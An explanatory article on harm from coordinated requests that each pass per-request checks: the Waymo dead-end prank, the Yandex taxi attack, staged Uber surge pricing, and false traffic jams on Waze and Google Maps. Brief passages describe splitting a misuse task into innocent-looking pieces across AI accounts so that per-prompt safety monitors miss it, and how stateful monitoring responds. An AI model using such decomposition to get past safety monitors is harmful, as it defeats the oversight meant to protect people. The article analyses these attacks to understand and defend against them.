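# Coordinated Harmless Requests That Add Up to Misuse

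## How can permitted requests add up to harm?

Ride-hailing services, navigation apps, review sites and AI services each handle requests from many people through one central system. Most of their safeguards check each request separately, such as whether a customer's card is valid, whether a review contains abuse, or whether a user is asking a chatbot for something dangerous. A group of users, or one person posing as a group, can pass every such check and still jam a street, raise a price or lower a restaurant's rating, because the harm comes from the requests' combined effect.

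In a small example from July 2025, software engineer Riley Walz gathered about 50 people at dusk on what he called San Francisco's longest dead-end street, and they all ordered driverless taxis from Waymo at the same time. *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025) reports, based on Walz's own posts, that nobody got in. The cars left after about ten minutes, and Waymo charged a $5 no-show fee. Waymo eventually disabled all rides within two blocks until the morning.

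Some details are uncertain. Walz went public only in October, and most of what is known about the evening comes from him. SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead End SF Street* (2025) suggested a spot near the Presidio but called the location unclear, while Hoodline's *So-Called 'First Waymo DDoS' Attack Came from Same Tech Prankster* (2025) places it on Telegraph Hill, near Coit Tower. The headlines also give 50 as the number of cars, but Walz was counting people. According to Carscoops (2025), a Waymo spokesperson said the service can automatically detect and limit rides to one area, and so kept further cars away. The number that arrived may have been well under 50. The harm was mild in any case. Walz remembered three or four human drivers, who laughed and drove around. The people most likely to lose out were those nearby who wanted a real ride, because the group had taken the closest cars and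 Waymo had then closed the area.

In each order, a customer with an account stood at a real pickup point and asked for a car. According to Waymo's help pages, a customer who fails to turn up may have to pay a fee after the car has waited, normally for up to five minutes. The stricter terms of service that Waymo (2023) published forbid any use that could "overburden" the service, and any use other than the intended one, which is transport. On a fair reading, Walz's group broke both clauses, but neither breach was visible in a single order. One order does not overburden the service, so the first clause applies only to the fifty together. The second depends on whether the customer means to ride, which Waymo learns only after the car has come and waited. The terms therefore gave Waymo grounds to act against the group afterwards, but no way to identify a bad order as it came in.

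### The problem stated exactly

A *per-request check* is a rule or classifier that judges one request, conversation or account without looking at the others. Write the requests as x₁, …, xₙ, and let the check c return 1 for "allow" and 0 for "refuse". Together the requests bring about some state of affairs, F(x₁, …, xₙ): how many cars stand in the street, what fare the app shows, what a user has managed to put together on a laptop. Call the set of harmful states H. The trouble is that both of these can hold at once:

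c(xᵢ) = 1 for every i, and F(x₁, …, xₙ) ∈ H.

A stricter check on individual orders can't prevent the jam without also refusing harmless orders. Suppose it prevents the jam by refusing some of the fifty orders, including x₇. Because the check evaluates x₇ alone, its verdict can't depend on what the other forty-nine people are doing. It would therefore also refuse x₇ on an evening when they had stayed at home and x₇ would have put one car in an empty street. If the fifty orders were spread over fifty evenings, they would harm nobody, but the check would still refuse the same ones. Refusing orders at random doesn't help either, since each order's odds of refusal are the same in both cases.

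The check needs another input to tell the two sets apart, such as the number of open orders on that street. Adding that input turns the per-request check into a form of *aggregate monitoring*, which means looking for harm or coordination in patterns across many requests, users or accounts. Waymo's limit on rides to one area is about the simplest version.

The argument applies only when the harmful and harmless sets are made up of the same kinds of request. If the attackers' orders differ from honest ones, for instance by using a stolen card or a forged location, a check on each request can detect them. A service can also make every request more expensive or limit how many are made. A $50 no-show fee might well have deterred Walz's friends, but customers who missed a car by accident would also have to pay it.

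*Runaway Reaction* (2026) reaches a related result about "skills", add-on packages that give an AI agent new capabilities. It defines what a skill can do as the set of all ordered arrangements of its capabilities. When two skills combine, the joint set contains both separate sets, so if the combination is safe, each skill is safe. But two safe skills can form an unsafe combination, because the joint set also contains arrangements that mix capabilities from both. If two skills each have two capabilities, with none in common, each skill has four arrangements, while the combined skill has 64. An inspector who clears the skills separately has therefore checked only eight of the 64. The theorem is elementary and doesn't show how many of the other 56 are dangerous, but it does show that checking the skills separately can't establish whether those 56 are safe.

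*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) says that detecting misuse of chatbots from individual prompts is impossible. That seems too strong as a general claim, since plenty of people ask for forbidden things outright and a check on the single prompt can stop them, but it is true of tasks that an attacker has split into innocent-looking pieces. Standard safety monitors have this gap in practice. According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), they classify an interaction from the current context only, which makes them per-request checks in the sense used here.

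### Four ways in which requests combine

F can take quite different forms, and a defender has to watch for different things in each.

Requests can add up to harm by exceeding what a system can handle. On the dead-end street, only the number of orders mattered, and there was no jam until there were more cars than the street could hold. The requests needn't come from people. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out electricity in nearly a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation as a precaution before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, and that a sudden spike in confirmation requests produced a backlog. Some of the resulting delays added to the congestion.

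Requests can also distort an estimate without exhausting any capacity. Navigation apps infer the speed of traffic from the phones on a road, and an artist in Berlin made Google Maps show a jam by wheeling 99 phones in a cart. The phones were moving slowly, but the software wrongly counted them as 99 people in traffic.

Permitted requests can also cause harm by triggering an automatic rule. Waymo's *Trip pricing* lists demand and availability around the pickup point among the factors that set a fare, so a cluster of orders can in principle raise the price for other riders nearby. Ride-hailing drivers have exploited a similar rule by going offline together until the app adds a surge price, the extra fare it charges when demand exceeds the supply of available drivers. Safeguards can be rules of this kind too. When Waymo suspended service on two blocks until morning, it stopped the prank but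 also cut off everyone who lived there.

Finally, requests can supply parts that someone assembles outside the system. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* cites people who sought remote jobs under false identities and asked an AI model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, both ordinary requests. In the attacks that *Magnet* (2026) constructs for its experiments, the AI never sees the complete task in a single context.

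In this last way, unlike the others, the operator can't observe the harm directly. A ride-hailing company can see cars piling up and a mapping company can send someone to look at the road, so both can measure the harmful state without first working out who caused it. An AI company whose users take the pieces elsewhere can't do this. Its servers run normally throughout, so it has to infer the harm from the requests themselves, which is much harder.

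### Plans, Sybil accounts and crowds

*Coordination* here means several accounts acting on a shared plan, whether one person or many people run them. Walz's group consisted of many real people. A single actor can instead use *Sybil accounts*, which are accounts or simulated devices that one person controls but that appear to belong to many people. Waymo's terms prohibit this by limiting each customer to one account, and the company reserves the right to deactivate duplicates, but fifty friends with one account each would comply with the rule.

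Crowds can also cause harm without any plan. Walz supposed that his stunt was not much different from the end of a big concert, and Waymo's spokesperson said that simultaneous requests from busy places are not unusual. The events of 4 July 2026 suggest that a crowd can do far more damage than a prank. After the fireworks in San Francisco, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, and some ran out of power, so crews had to tow them, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). One resident sat in traffic for two hours, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) reports that the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state's transport secretary that immobilised robotaxis had blocked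 key streets and eventually brought traffic to a standstill. Waymo blamed severe congestion, large numbers of travellers and unplanned road closures.

The fireworks would have clogged the Presidio without any robotaxis, and how much the robotaxis worsened the traffic is disputed, so this isn't a pure case of requests adding up. But permitted trips can end in gridlock without anyone planning it, which makes gridlock poor evidence of a plan. Whether there was a plan hardly matters if a monitor's job is to keep a street clear, since too many cars block it either way, but it matters a great deal if the monitor bans accounts.

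Handling cars one at a time has the same weakness as handling requests one at a time. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that pictures from the December power cut show some robotaxis blocking others. An operator may have to move certain cars first to clear the jam, which Smith suspects is difficult for a system that treats each vehicle as independent. He also speculates that Waymo mismanaged its queue of requests for remote help, which could make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would.

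These cases fit awkwardly into the categories researchers use for AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, allows only one layer per incident in its coding rules. Harm that exists only in aggregate goes in a "systemic" layer, along with damage to markets and institutions, while cases where someone uses a working system against another person go in a layer for human interaction. Walz's prank fits both layers.

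On 1 September 2022, dozens of cars from Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest taxi service, converged on one address on Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main road into central Moscow. The incident looks at first like the San Francisco prank with human drivers. In a statement in Vice's *Hackers Create Traffic Jam in Moscow by Ordering Dozens of Taxis*, the company said that several dozen drivers had received "bulk orders" from attackers and that it had resolved the matter in less than an hour. Security Affairs (2022) reports that drivers were stuck for about 40 minutes and the street was blocked for more than two hours, while Hackread's *Anonymous hacked Russian Yandex taxi app causing a massive traffic jam* (2022) gives three hours for the blockage.

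The method was different, however. *Hacked Russian Taxi App Orders Dozens of Cabs to the Same Address* (Holderith, 2022) reports that Yandex confirmed a breach and ruled out a glitch. Newsweek reports that the company had fixed the vulnerability that let the intruders in. Oleg Shakirov, a Russian cyber policy expert cited by Hackread, said the hackers had bypassed security mechanisms and created bogus orders. The hacker collective Anonymous and the IT Army of Ukraine both claimed the attack. Yandex declined to give Vice further details, so it is unclear whether the intruders injected the orders directly or ran them through Sybil accounts.

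If Yandex's account is right, the orders in Moscow depended on a software flaw, and a working check on each order might have blocked them. Waymo had no such flaw to fix, because its software had done what its customers asked. Yandex seems to have thought that fixing the flaw wasn't enough, since it said it had also improved its algorithm for detecting such attacks.

### The likeness to a denial-of-service attack

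Walz advertised his prank as the first "Waymo DDoS". In a distributed denial-of-service attack, an attacker uses many machines to send a server more requests than it can handle, so it can no longer serve its real users. Futurism's *End of the Road* compares this to protesters who fill a restaurant so that diners can't get in. The comparison holds because each request may look like legitimate traffic, the attack works by using up capacity, and blocking any one sender achieves almost nothing.

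An attacker on the internet usually controls hijacked machines, so one more request costs almost nothing. Walz, by contrast, had to persuade fifty people to stand in a street, each with an account and a means of payment, and their fees came to about $250 at $5 each. The capacity they tied up was also physical. A server recovers soon after the flood of requests ends, but cars in a dead end still have to drive out, and the people stuck behind them may never have used the service.

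The comparison can also suggest the wrong remedy. *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered* (Hong, 2026) presents the prank as an example of the cybersecurity risks of connected cars, and includes a call from Louay Abdelkader of the software company QNX to treat cyber protection as seriously as airbags. That advice may help against break-ins like the one in Moscow, but Walz's group didn't break into anything, and better-secured cars would have responded to the same fifty orders.

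Denial of service is a model for only one of the four ways requests combine, which is exhausting a capacity. A false traffic jam, an artificial surge price or a task split across several AI accounts leaves the service running for everyone, so an operator who watches only for outages will miss them.

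## How do drivers raise prices by going offline together?

A surge price depends on how many drivers the software counts as available. If enough drivers switch off their apps at the same moment, the fare goes up, and they then switch back on to collect the higher fare. A check on any one driver would find nothing wrong, because drivers can log off whenever they like.

### Why a driver can leave and still collect the surge

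Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, split the price of an Uber ride into two parts:

p = p_base + p_surge(D, S)

The base cost covers fixed fees and a charge for each minute and mile. At Uber's 2019 rates, a five-mile, 15-minute trip from Reagan National Airport, near Washington, would have had a base cost of $15.71. The surge fee depends on the demand for rides, D, and the supply of drivers, S. Uber keeps the exact formula secret, but the higher fare is meant to get some customers to wait and some drivers to come to the area.

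A real shortage lasts until drivers arrive from elsewhere. In a staged shortage, drivers wait nearby with their apps off and can be back online within seconds. The pricing software takes longer to react, so drivers who accept a customer straight away get the higher fare meant to attract extra drivers, even though they never left the area.

### What drivers and reporters described

In August 2017 the University of Warwick announced a study of Uber drivers by Mareike Möhlmann and Ola Henfridsson of its business school and Lior Zalmanson of New York University. They interviewed drivers in London and New York and analysed 1,012 posts on UberPeople, a drivers' forum. "Guys stay logged off until surge," one driver wrote. When another warned that Uber would find out, the first replied that the company already knew, because "it happens every week", and added that "deactivation en masse" was coming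 soon. The university presents the phrase as meaning a planned mass switch-off. But "deactivation" is also the industry's word for closing a driver's account, so the driver may have been predicting a punishment.

*Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) is mainly about how people cope with being managed by software. It lists gaming the system as one of four responses, alongside guessing at its rules, resisting it and switching to competitors. Interviews and forum posts can show that drivers knew the trick and urged each other to use it, but they are poor evidence of how often drivers did so or how often the fare rose. Uber replied that the behaviour was "neither widespread or permissible", in a statement quoted by SFist, and said it had technical safeguards against it. The published findings don't contradict Uber's claim that the behaviour wasn't widespread.

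Two years later, WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* reported a more concrete case, in which 120 to 150 drivers would gather in the airport's waiting lot before the evening rush. Several times a night they switched off their apps together for a minute or two, then switched them back on once the fare was high enough. They said they did it because the companies paid too little. One driver said the group knew when planes would land and logged off five minutes beforehand, which produced surges of $10, $12 and sometimes $19. Lyft responded that drivers who tampered with prices could lose their accounts. A month later, BGR (2019) reported that WJLA had found the same practice in other parts of the country.

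### A game between two drivers

Schröder and colleagues took Reagan National as their starting point and asked when logging off pays. In their simplest model, two drivers wait for an average of D customers, where D is between 1 and 2, and each driver can serve one. Customers pay whatever the app asks. If S drivers are online and M is the largest possible surge fee, the fare is:

p(S, D) = p_base, if S ≥ D

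p(S, D) = p_base + M × (D − S)/D, if S < D

If both drivers stay online, each finds a customer with probability D/2 and earns the base fare. If one logs off, the fare rises to p(1, D). The driver who stayed is certain to find a customer at that fare, while the other returns to the remaining demand and finds a customer with probability D − 1. If both log off, the fare rises to p_base + M, and when they return, each again finds a customer with probability D/2.

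With a base fare of $10, each driver can expect to earn:

| Maximum surge and demand | Both stay online | Only one logs off | Both log off |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20, 1.5 customers | $7.50 each | $16.67 online, $8.33 offline | $22.50 each |
| $20, 1.2 customers | $6.00 each | $13.33 online, $2.67 offline | $18.00 each |
| $5, 1.2 customers | $6.00 each | $10.83 online, $2.17 offline | $9.00 each |

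With a $20 surge and demand of 1.5, a driver earns more by logging off, whatever the other driver does. The driver earns $8.33 instead of $7.50 if the other stays online, and $22.50 instead of $16.67 if the other logs off too. The drivers don't need an agreement, or even to know each other. At this surge level, logging off is better in both cases whenever demand is above about 1.45.

When demand falls to 1.2, a driver who logs off alone earns $2.67 instead of $6.00. If the other driver also logs off, however, logging off pays $18.00 and staying online pays only $13.33. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. It is a Nash equilibrium for both drivers to stay online and another for both to log off, meaning that neither driver gains by changing course alone, so the outcome depends on trust. With these payoffs, logging off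 has the higher expected earnings if the chance that the other driver will do so is above about 42%.

Cutting the maximum surge to $5 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Each driver would earn $9.00 if both logged off, compared with $6.00 if both stayed online. But each earns more by staying online, whatever the other does. If one driver logs off, for example, the other can earn $10.83 by staying. Without a way to enforce an agreement to log off, both stay online.

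### From two drivers to a full waiting lot

When one driver in a large lot logs off, the fare barely rises. In a version of the game with 100 drivers, 100 customers and a $20 maximum surge, it rises by 20 cents. Drivers who stay online get the first customers and collect the surge that the others created, so each driver does better by staying online, even when the group would gain if drivers logged off together.

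Schröder and colleagues also calculated how much an airport's drivers could earn by acting together. Their figures, loosely based on Reagan National, were 160 drivers, 30-minute round trips, two ride requests a minute, a $16 base fare and a $20 maximum surge. If everyone stays online, about 100 drivers are waiting at any time and each earns $12 an hour on average. The surge starts only when fewer than 60 are waiting online, so about 40 have to log off before the fare rises. The group earns most with 91 of the 160 offline. The fare then rises to $27.14 and average pay to $14.39 an hour, a gain of about 20%.

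The 91 drivers earn nothing while they are offline, so the arrangement lasts only if drivers take turns. In the simulation, each stays off for at most 20 minutes and doesn't take part again until after the next ride. Schröder and colleagues chose some of the figures so that surges would appear, so the model illustrates the mechanism more than it estimates real earnings. It does suggest that faster pricing software wouldn't solve the problem. Fares in the model respond instantly, so no driver can profit from their own absence, but the drivers still gain as a group.

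### Searching Uber's prices for the same pattern

Outsiders can't see how many drivers are online, but in 2019 they could ask Uber for fare estimates. Between 31 May and 25 June, Schröder and colleagues recorded about 28 million estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. They then looked for places where prices behaved as they did at Reagan National.

To compare routes, they divided each fare by its base cost and measured how the ratio changed from one minute to the next. Two things move it. Base costs drift slowly with traffic, which, together with rounding, produces changes of typically about 0.3% of the base cost. Surge fees jump by much more, typically about 5% in a minute. The distribution of changes therefore looks like two bell curves on top of each other, both centred on zero, plus a spike for the minutes in which nothing happened:

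P(Δp) = w₀ δ(Δp) + w_base N(0, σ²_base) + w_surge N(0, σ²_surge)

Here δ is the spike at zero, N is a bell curve with the given variance, and each w is the share of minutes in that part. A large σ_surge means strong surges, and a large w_surge means frequent ones. Reagan National had strong and frequent surges, as did routes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai, where short surges came one after another, particularly in the evening. Brussels and Johannesburg had essentially no surges, and San Francisco's airport had strong but rare ones.

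The evidence for manipulation is strongest at Reagan National itself. Between about 7pm and 3am, the fare there repeatedly jumped by about $10 for 20 minutes at a time, although traffic was light and the base cost was steady. Uber Black, the company's premium service, had almost no surges at the airport on the day examined, although its customers arrive on the same flights. The number of seats on arriving planes also explained little, with a correlation of at most 0.31 with the surge fee that evening. This low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because staged surges should also follow the flights if drivers timed their log-offs by the landings, as one driver said.

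For the other cities, the only evidence is the resemblance. Short, frequent surges could also come from customers who arrive in bursts. This probably happened at the 12 train stations in the sample, where a single train can bring a crowd to the kerb at once and surges were strong at every station. The places also varied gradually, with no clear gap between suspicious and ordinary ones, and Schröder and colleagues accept that their results don't prove that drivers staged the surges. The method is useful for deciding where to look, but confirming a case takes the companies' records of who logged off and when, which researchers usually don't have.

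### Would a cap on surge prices help?

Uber capped the surge fee at Reagan National after the 2019 reports, which is why the peaks in the price data are all about the same height. The surges continued after the cap, which is a reason to doubt that it worked.

In the simple game, capping the surge helps only when demand is low. With 1.2 customers for two drivers, a cap below about $9 turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, and both drivers stay online. But with two customers, logging off is the better choice for any surge above zero, because neither driver risks going without a ride.

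Schröder and colleagues go further and argue that a cap can backfire if customers are sensitive to price. A very high surge drives customers away, which makes logging off risky, and a cap removes some of that risk. Suppose there are two potential customers, the base fare is $10, and demand drops by 3% for every dollar of surge, the strongest response the paper considers:

| Maximum surge | Both stay online | Only one logs off | Both log off | Result |
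|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10.00 each | $20.00 online, $8.00 offline | $12.00 each | Both stay online |
| $10 | $10.00 each | $15.00 online, $10.50 offline | $14.00 each | One logs off |
| $5 | $10.00 each | $12.50 online, $10.63 offline | $12.75 each | Both log off |

When the price increase is $20, neither driver wants to be the one who logs off. Both log off without any agreement when it is $5, because few customers leave over such a small increase.

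Passengers might still prefer the cap, since a frequent $5 surcharge could cost them less than an occasional $20 one. Caps may also have benefits that a two-driver game doesn't capture. In the paper's version with many drivers and the same price sensitivity, the group earns most from a surge of $11.67. Under a $20 maximum, 58% of the drivers have to log off to produce that surge, but under a $12 maximum 97% do, which ought to be much harder to organise.

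Schröder and colleagues prefer remedies that change the market instead of the price. Shared rides let the same drivers serve more customers, which lowers the demand for cars and makes it riskier for drivers to go offline. Better public transport gives passengers an alternative when fares jump. Schröder and colleagues suspect that staged surges may be more common in the evening and at night partly because fewer trains and buses run then. Both remedies are slow, and a ride-hailing company can't add bus routes by itself.

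### DoorDash drivers and #DeclineNow

Drivers for DoorDash, the largest food delivery service in the United States, found a way to push up pay without the careful timing that a mass log-off needs. In 2019, two of them, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. They had noticed that when a driver declined an order, DoorDash seemed to offer it to someone else for slightly more, perhaps 25 cents, so they asked drivers to decline everything below $7. By 2021 the campaign's Facebook group had more than 26,000 members, according to Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers' #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay*. This was a small share of the workforce; DoorDash reported over 6 million drivers the following year.

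In the drivers' own test of the strategy, those who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour before expenses, and those who declined low offers earned $21.15. This is weak evidence for the campaign's distinctive claim that each refusal raises the next driver's pay, because a driver who picks the best orders will probably earn more even if nobody else joins in.

*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) uses a model to study that claim. One order arrives at each time-step, and the platform offers it to a randomly chosen idle driver. Members of the collective decline until the pay reaches their threshold, while everyone else accepts any offer. After each refusal, the platform raises the pay by a fixed amount and again picks an idle driver at random, possibly the same one. A driver who accepts is busy for b time-steps, so a platform with N drivers has a surplus of drivers whenever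 N is greater than b.

The main result is that declining work raises the average pay of all drivers, whatever the size of the collective. This follows fairly directly from the assumptions that refusals can only push pay up, that the platform always pays the higher amount, and that no customer cancels. The more useful finding is that drivers always earn more by joining the collective when there is no surplus of workers. When there is a surplus, they earn more by joining only if it is small or the collective is large.

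In the paper's example, pay for an order starts at $4 and rises by 25 cents with each refusal. Members accept no less than $7, so an order must be declined 12 times before a member will take it. Without a surplus of drivers, at most one driver is free when an order comes in, so a member can keep declining the same order until it reaches $7. At two deliveries an hour, members earn $6 an hour more than non-members.

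With a surplus of drivers, each offer of an order goes to a random idle driver, and any non-member will accept it. If a share q of the idle drivers are members, a member ends up with the order only when members are picked 13 times in a row, which has probability q¹³. If half of the idle drivers are members, that happens about once in 8,000 orders. Even if 90% are, it happens only about one time in four. The non-members who take the other orders earn an average of $1.14 extra on each without having declined anything. A surplus therefore weakens the collective, because its gains go to people outside it and members have a reason to leave.

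Real-world driver surpluses can be large. Sigg and colleagues cite a study of a big Asian city where 200 to 650 ride-hailing drivers competed for fewer than 75 jobs. They propose that collectives work in shifts. If 80 of 100 drivers are members and split into two shifts, only 60 drivers are on the road at a time, so fewer drivers compete for each order. But members then make up two-thirds of the drivers on the road instead of four-fifths. In the simulations, shifts work well for large collectives, but the more drivers there are, the larger the collective has to be.

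### How platforms respond, and whether the tactics still work

By 2021, DoorDash had an incentive for drivers to accept orders. Those who accepted more than 70% and met some other targets could qualify for its "Top Dasher" programme, which gave them priority for new orders. Members of #DeclineNow had to give up that priority.

Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, interviewed 17 managers from ten food and grocery delivery platforms between July 2023 and April 2024. The managers described couriers who rejected orders to push up the fee, so the tactic was still in use. One platform had responded by capping the fee at £45 per order. If couriers kept rejecting an order for more than 15 minutes, it told the customer that no riders were available.

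A £45 ceiling seems to leave most of the tactic intact. Sigg and colleagues quote a 2023 post by James Farrar, who campaigns for gig workers, about a delivery that Deliveroo couriers had refused for 90 minutes. The offer rose from £6.04 to £9.20, still far below the ceiling. A 15-minute limit would have been more restrictive. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that workers who exploit a gap in the software end up testing the software for the company, which then closes the gap with rules that also bind couriers who never took part.

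The ride-hailing price data from Reagan National date from June 2019, and pricing may have changed a good deal since. In *Monopoly Busters Caucus Co-Chairs Press Uber and Lyft*, published by Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, four members of Congress cite a Consumer Reports investigation that found both companies routinely charged customers different prices for the same route at about the same time, with a 50% gap on one route in Minneapolis. If fares vary that much between customers, drivers may struggle to tell whether going offline together has raised prices, and higher fares may not raise their pay. Neither point has been tested in public, so it is unclear whether drivers at Uber or Lyft would still earn more by going offline together.

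Platforms can also respond to a shortage of workers without raising prices. One manager told Dasgupta and colleagues about a "circuit breaker" for times when demand exceeds the supply of couriers, such as during a strike. The software removes restaurants from the app so that customers place fewer orders. In the two-driver game, this means the platform closes the gap between D and S by lowering D. Couriers who log off to create a shortage then find less work when they return.

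## How does fake traffic mislead a navigation app?

Fake traffic distorts a navigation app's estimate by adding data to it rather than removing data, as drivers do when they log off together. Google Maps and Waze both estimate traffic from phones on the road, so anyone who can supply enough slow phones, real or simulated, can make a clear road look jammed. Checking the phones one at a time shows only a position and a low speed for each, which is normal for a car.

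### From phone positions to a detour

*Digital Eyes on the Road* (Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues, 2026) describes how navigation apps usually estimate traffic. Phones send their location and speed to the company, whose software matches these reports to stretches of road. It combines recent reports with past speeds and known incidents to give each stretch a traffic level. The app uses these levels to colour the map, estimate arrival times and choose routes. It diverts drivers only when the estimated time on the usual route exceeds the time on the next best one, so a red line on the map isn't enough to cause a detour.

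Suppose 20 real cars are driving along a one-kilometre street at 50 km/h, and 20 false devices report that they are crawling along it at 5 km/h. The mean speed is:

(20 × 50 + 20 × 5) / 40 = 27.5 km/h

The estimated time for the street rises from 72 seconds to 131, so the app will now recommend a detour if it adds less than 59 seconds. Drivers who take the detour lose time because the street is clear.

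The median, the middle speed when all the speeds are ranked, is harder to move. On the same street, 19 false devices would leave it at 50 km/h. But late at night, with only three real cars on the street, four false devices are a majority and the median drops to 5 km/h. An attacker therefore needs more devices when there are more real drivers.

### The experiments on Waze

In March 2014, students at the Technion, a university in Haifa, Israel, got Waze to show a traffic jam that didn't exist. Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues report in *Exploiting Social Navigation* that they used 15 simulated drivers and kept to campus roads, where a false jam would affect few outsiders. Many real Waze users still drove on those roads.

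Simulated cars that stood still had no effect on Waze, perhaps because they looked like people who had opened the app but not yet set off. Slow cars had no effect at first either, because everyone drives slowly on a campus. The researchers concluded that Waze compared current speeds with earlier ones on the same road. Once the drop in speed was large enough, the map showed a red line and a speed of 8 km/h, and the jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the simulated drivers had stopped. Waze's suggested route across the campus changed from a 1.5 km route taking three minutes to a 1.6 km route taking four. The team had made its simulated drivers behave like people, but the jam also appeared when it repeated the test without these disguises.

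*Ghost Riders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger series of tests, which the researchers first wrote up in November 2014. They chose rural roads in Texas with speed limits of 65, 45 and 25 mph and usually worked between 3am and 5am. They scanned the area continuously for real Waze users and stopped if any came near, which happened twice. A university ethics board had approved the study.

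One simulated car on an otherwise empty road was enough to make Waze mark the road as congested. This happened when the car's speed fell below about 40 mph on the highway, 20 mph on the local road and 15 mph on the residential street. The team got the same result on 18 other roads in five US states and British Columbia. If nobody else drove past, the jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes. In the biggest test, 1,000 simulated cars, all from one internet address, kept a jam on the map for most of an hour without any visible reaction from Waze. The app also moved a user to another route once the detour became quicker than the "congested" road. Given the team's precautions, that user was almost certainly one of its own test accounts, so the experiment shows that a false jam can change the app's directions, but not that it diverted any member of the public.

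Real roads usually have real drivers on them, so Wang and colleagues also tested how Waze settled conflicting reports. They sent slow and fast simulated cars past the same point in different proportions and worked out a rule that predicted the speed on the map:

v = (n_major × v_major + n_minor × v_mean) / (n_major + n_minor)

Here n_major is the number of cars in the larger group and v_major is their speed, n_minor is the number in the smaller group, and v_mean is the plain average over all the cars. Applied to the street in the earlier example, with real cars at 50 km/h and false ones at 5 km/h, it gives:

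| Cars on the street | Mean | Median | Rule inferred for Waze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 real, 4 false | 42.5 km/h | 50 km/h | 48.8 km/h |
| 20 real, 19 false | 28.1 km/h | 50 km/h | 39.3 km/h |
| 20 real, 21 false | 27.0 km/h | 5 km/h | 15.7 km/h |
| 3 real, 4 false | 24.3 km/h | 5 km/h | 13.3 km/h |

The app's rule for estimating speed falls between a mean and a median. Four false cars barely change the estimate for the busy street but lower the estimate for the quiet street nearly to zero. On the busy street, most of the drop happens when the false cars become the majority.

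Waze users can also manually report accidents, police and other hazards. These reports were easier to fake but had less effect. Ben Sinai and colleagues found that a manual report of a traffic jam put a notice on the map without changing anyone's route. A resident who invented an accident to keep through traffic off the street might have deterred some drivers, but the app would still have sent them that way. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a false accident stayed on the map for about half an hour unless two users in a row said it wasn't there. It also appeared on Google Maps, while the false congestion did not.

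### A cart of real phones

Google Maps had a similar weakness. The Berlin artist Simon Weckert made the news in February 2020 with a performance that used real phones instead of simulated devices. He pulled a cart of 99 phones along a nearly empty street at walking pace, and after about an hour the app showed a long red line. Each phone had its own SIM card, according to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020). Weckert confirmed that the performance was real in a later interview, Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020).

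The trick was easier to disrupt than the pictures suggest. Technology Decisions' *Little red wagon causes 'traffic jam' on Google Maps* reports that it worked only while the cart was moving up and down the same street, and that the jam vanished when another vehicle using Maps drove past. If that second-hand account is right, Google's software must have given the passing car far more weight than a phone in the cart. A simple average would barely have changed, since with 99 phones at 5 km/h and one car at 50 km/h, the mean is still below 5.5 km/h and the median is 5. Giving the car more weight makes sense because nobody can drive at normal speed through a real jam. Waze seems to have been less responsive when Wang and colleagues tested it. In one test, two fast cars that came by every ten minutes failed to clear a jam made by three slow ones.

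The work won the Art Division's Social Impact Award at the 24th Japan Media Arts Festival. According to the award page, it affected the physical world because the app steers cars away from a street that has turned red. The page doesn't identify any driver who was diverted, and if one passing car could clear the jam, few drivers can have been diverted.

Weckert got the idea from a May Day demonstration in Berlin, which the app had misidentified as a traffic jam. The demonstrators were carrying a large number of phones slowly along a road, with no plan to mislead anyone.

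In 2022, Cihan Eryonucu and Panos Papadimitratos of KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, published *Sybil-Based Attacks on Google Maps*. In *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation*, Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos (2025) count it and the two Waze studies as successful attacks on commercial apps carried out without devices in the affected area. An attacker with simulated devices avoids the limits of a cart, which is expensive and conspicuous and can be in only one street at a time.

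### What a false jam would cost other drivers

Researchers can't ethically jam a real city to measure the damage, so Söderhäll and colleagues built a navigation service inside a traffic simulator. They simulated 24 hours of traffic in Ingolstadt, Germany, with 187,500 vehicles, half of them using the service. The service averaged the speeds reported over the previous five minutes and sent each user along the quickest route.

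The researchers first tried to divert a single driver. On three roads with no other users, one false car was enough, as in the Waze tests. Where real users were driving, it took four false cars to divert the driver from one road, six for a stretch of two roads and twelve for a stretch of three. The false cars also have to raise the route's estimated time above that of the next best route, so a driver with a good alternative is easier to divert.

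The researchers then ran 54 attacks on larger numbers of drivers, with six sets of target roads, three times of day and three durations of up to an hour. Diverted drivers took 20% longer on average over the part of the trip that changed. The attacks had no clear effect on drivers who used the target roads anyway. False cars made up only about 3% of the app's users across the city, but an average of 76% on the target roads. An operator who looked for an unusual number of users across the whole city could easily miss them.

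A false jam can also become easier to maintain once drivers start avoiding it. Each driver who takes the detour is one fewer to report that the road is clear, so the attacker needs fewer devices to keep the jam going. One of the simulated attacks sent 110 extra app users onto a side route, and the researchers think such diversions can cause real congestion.

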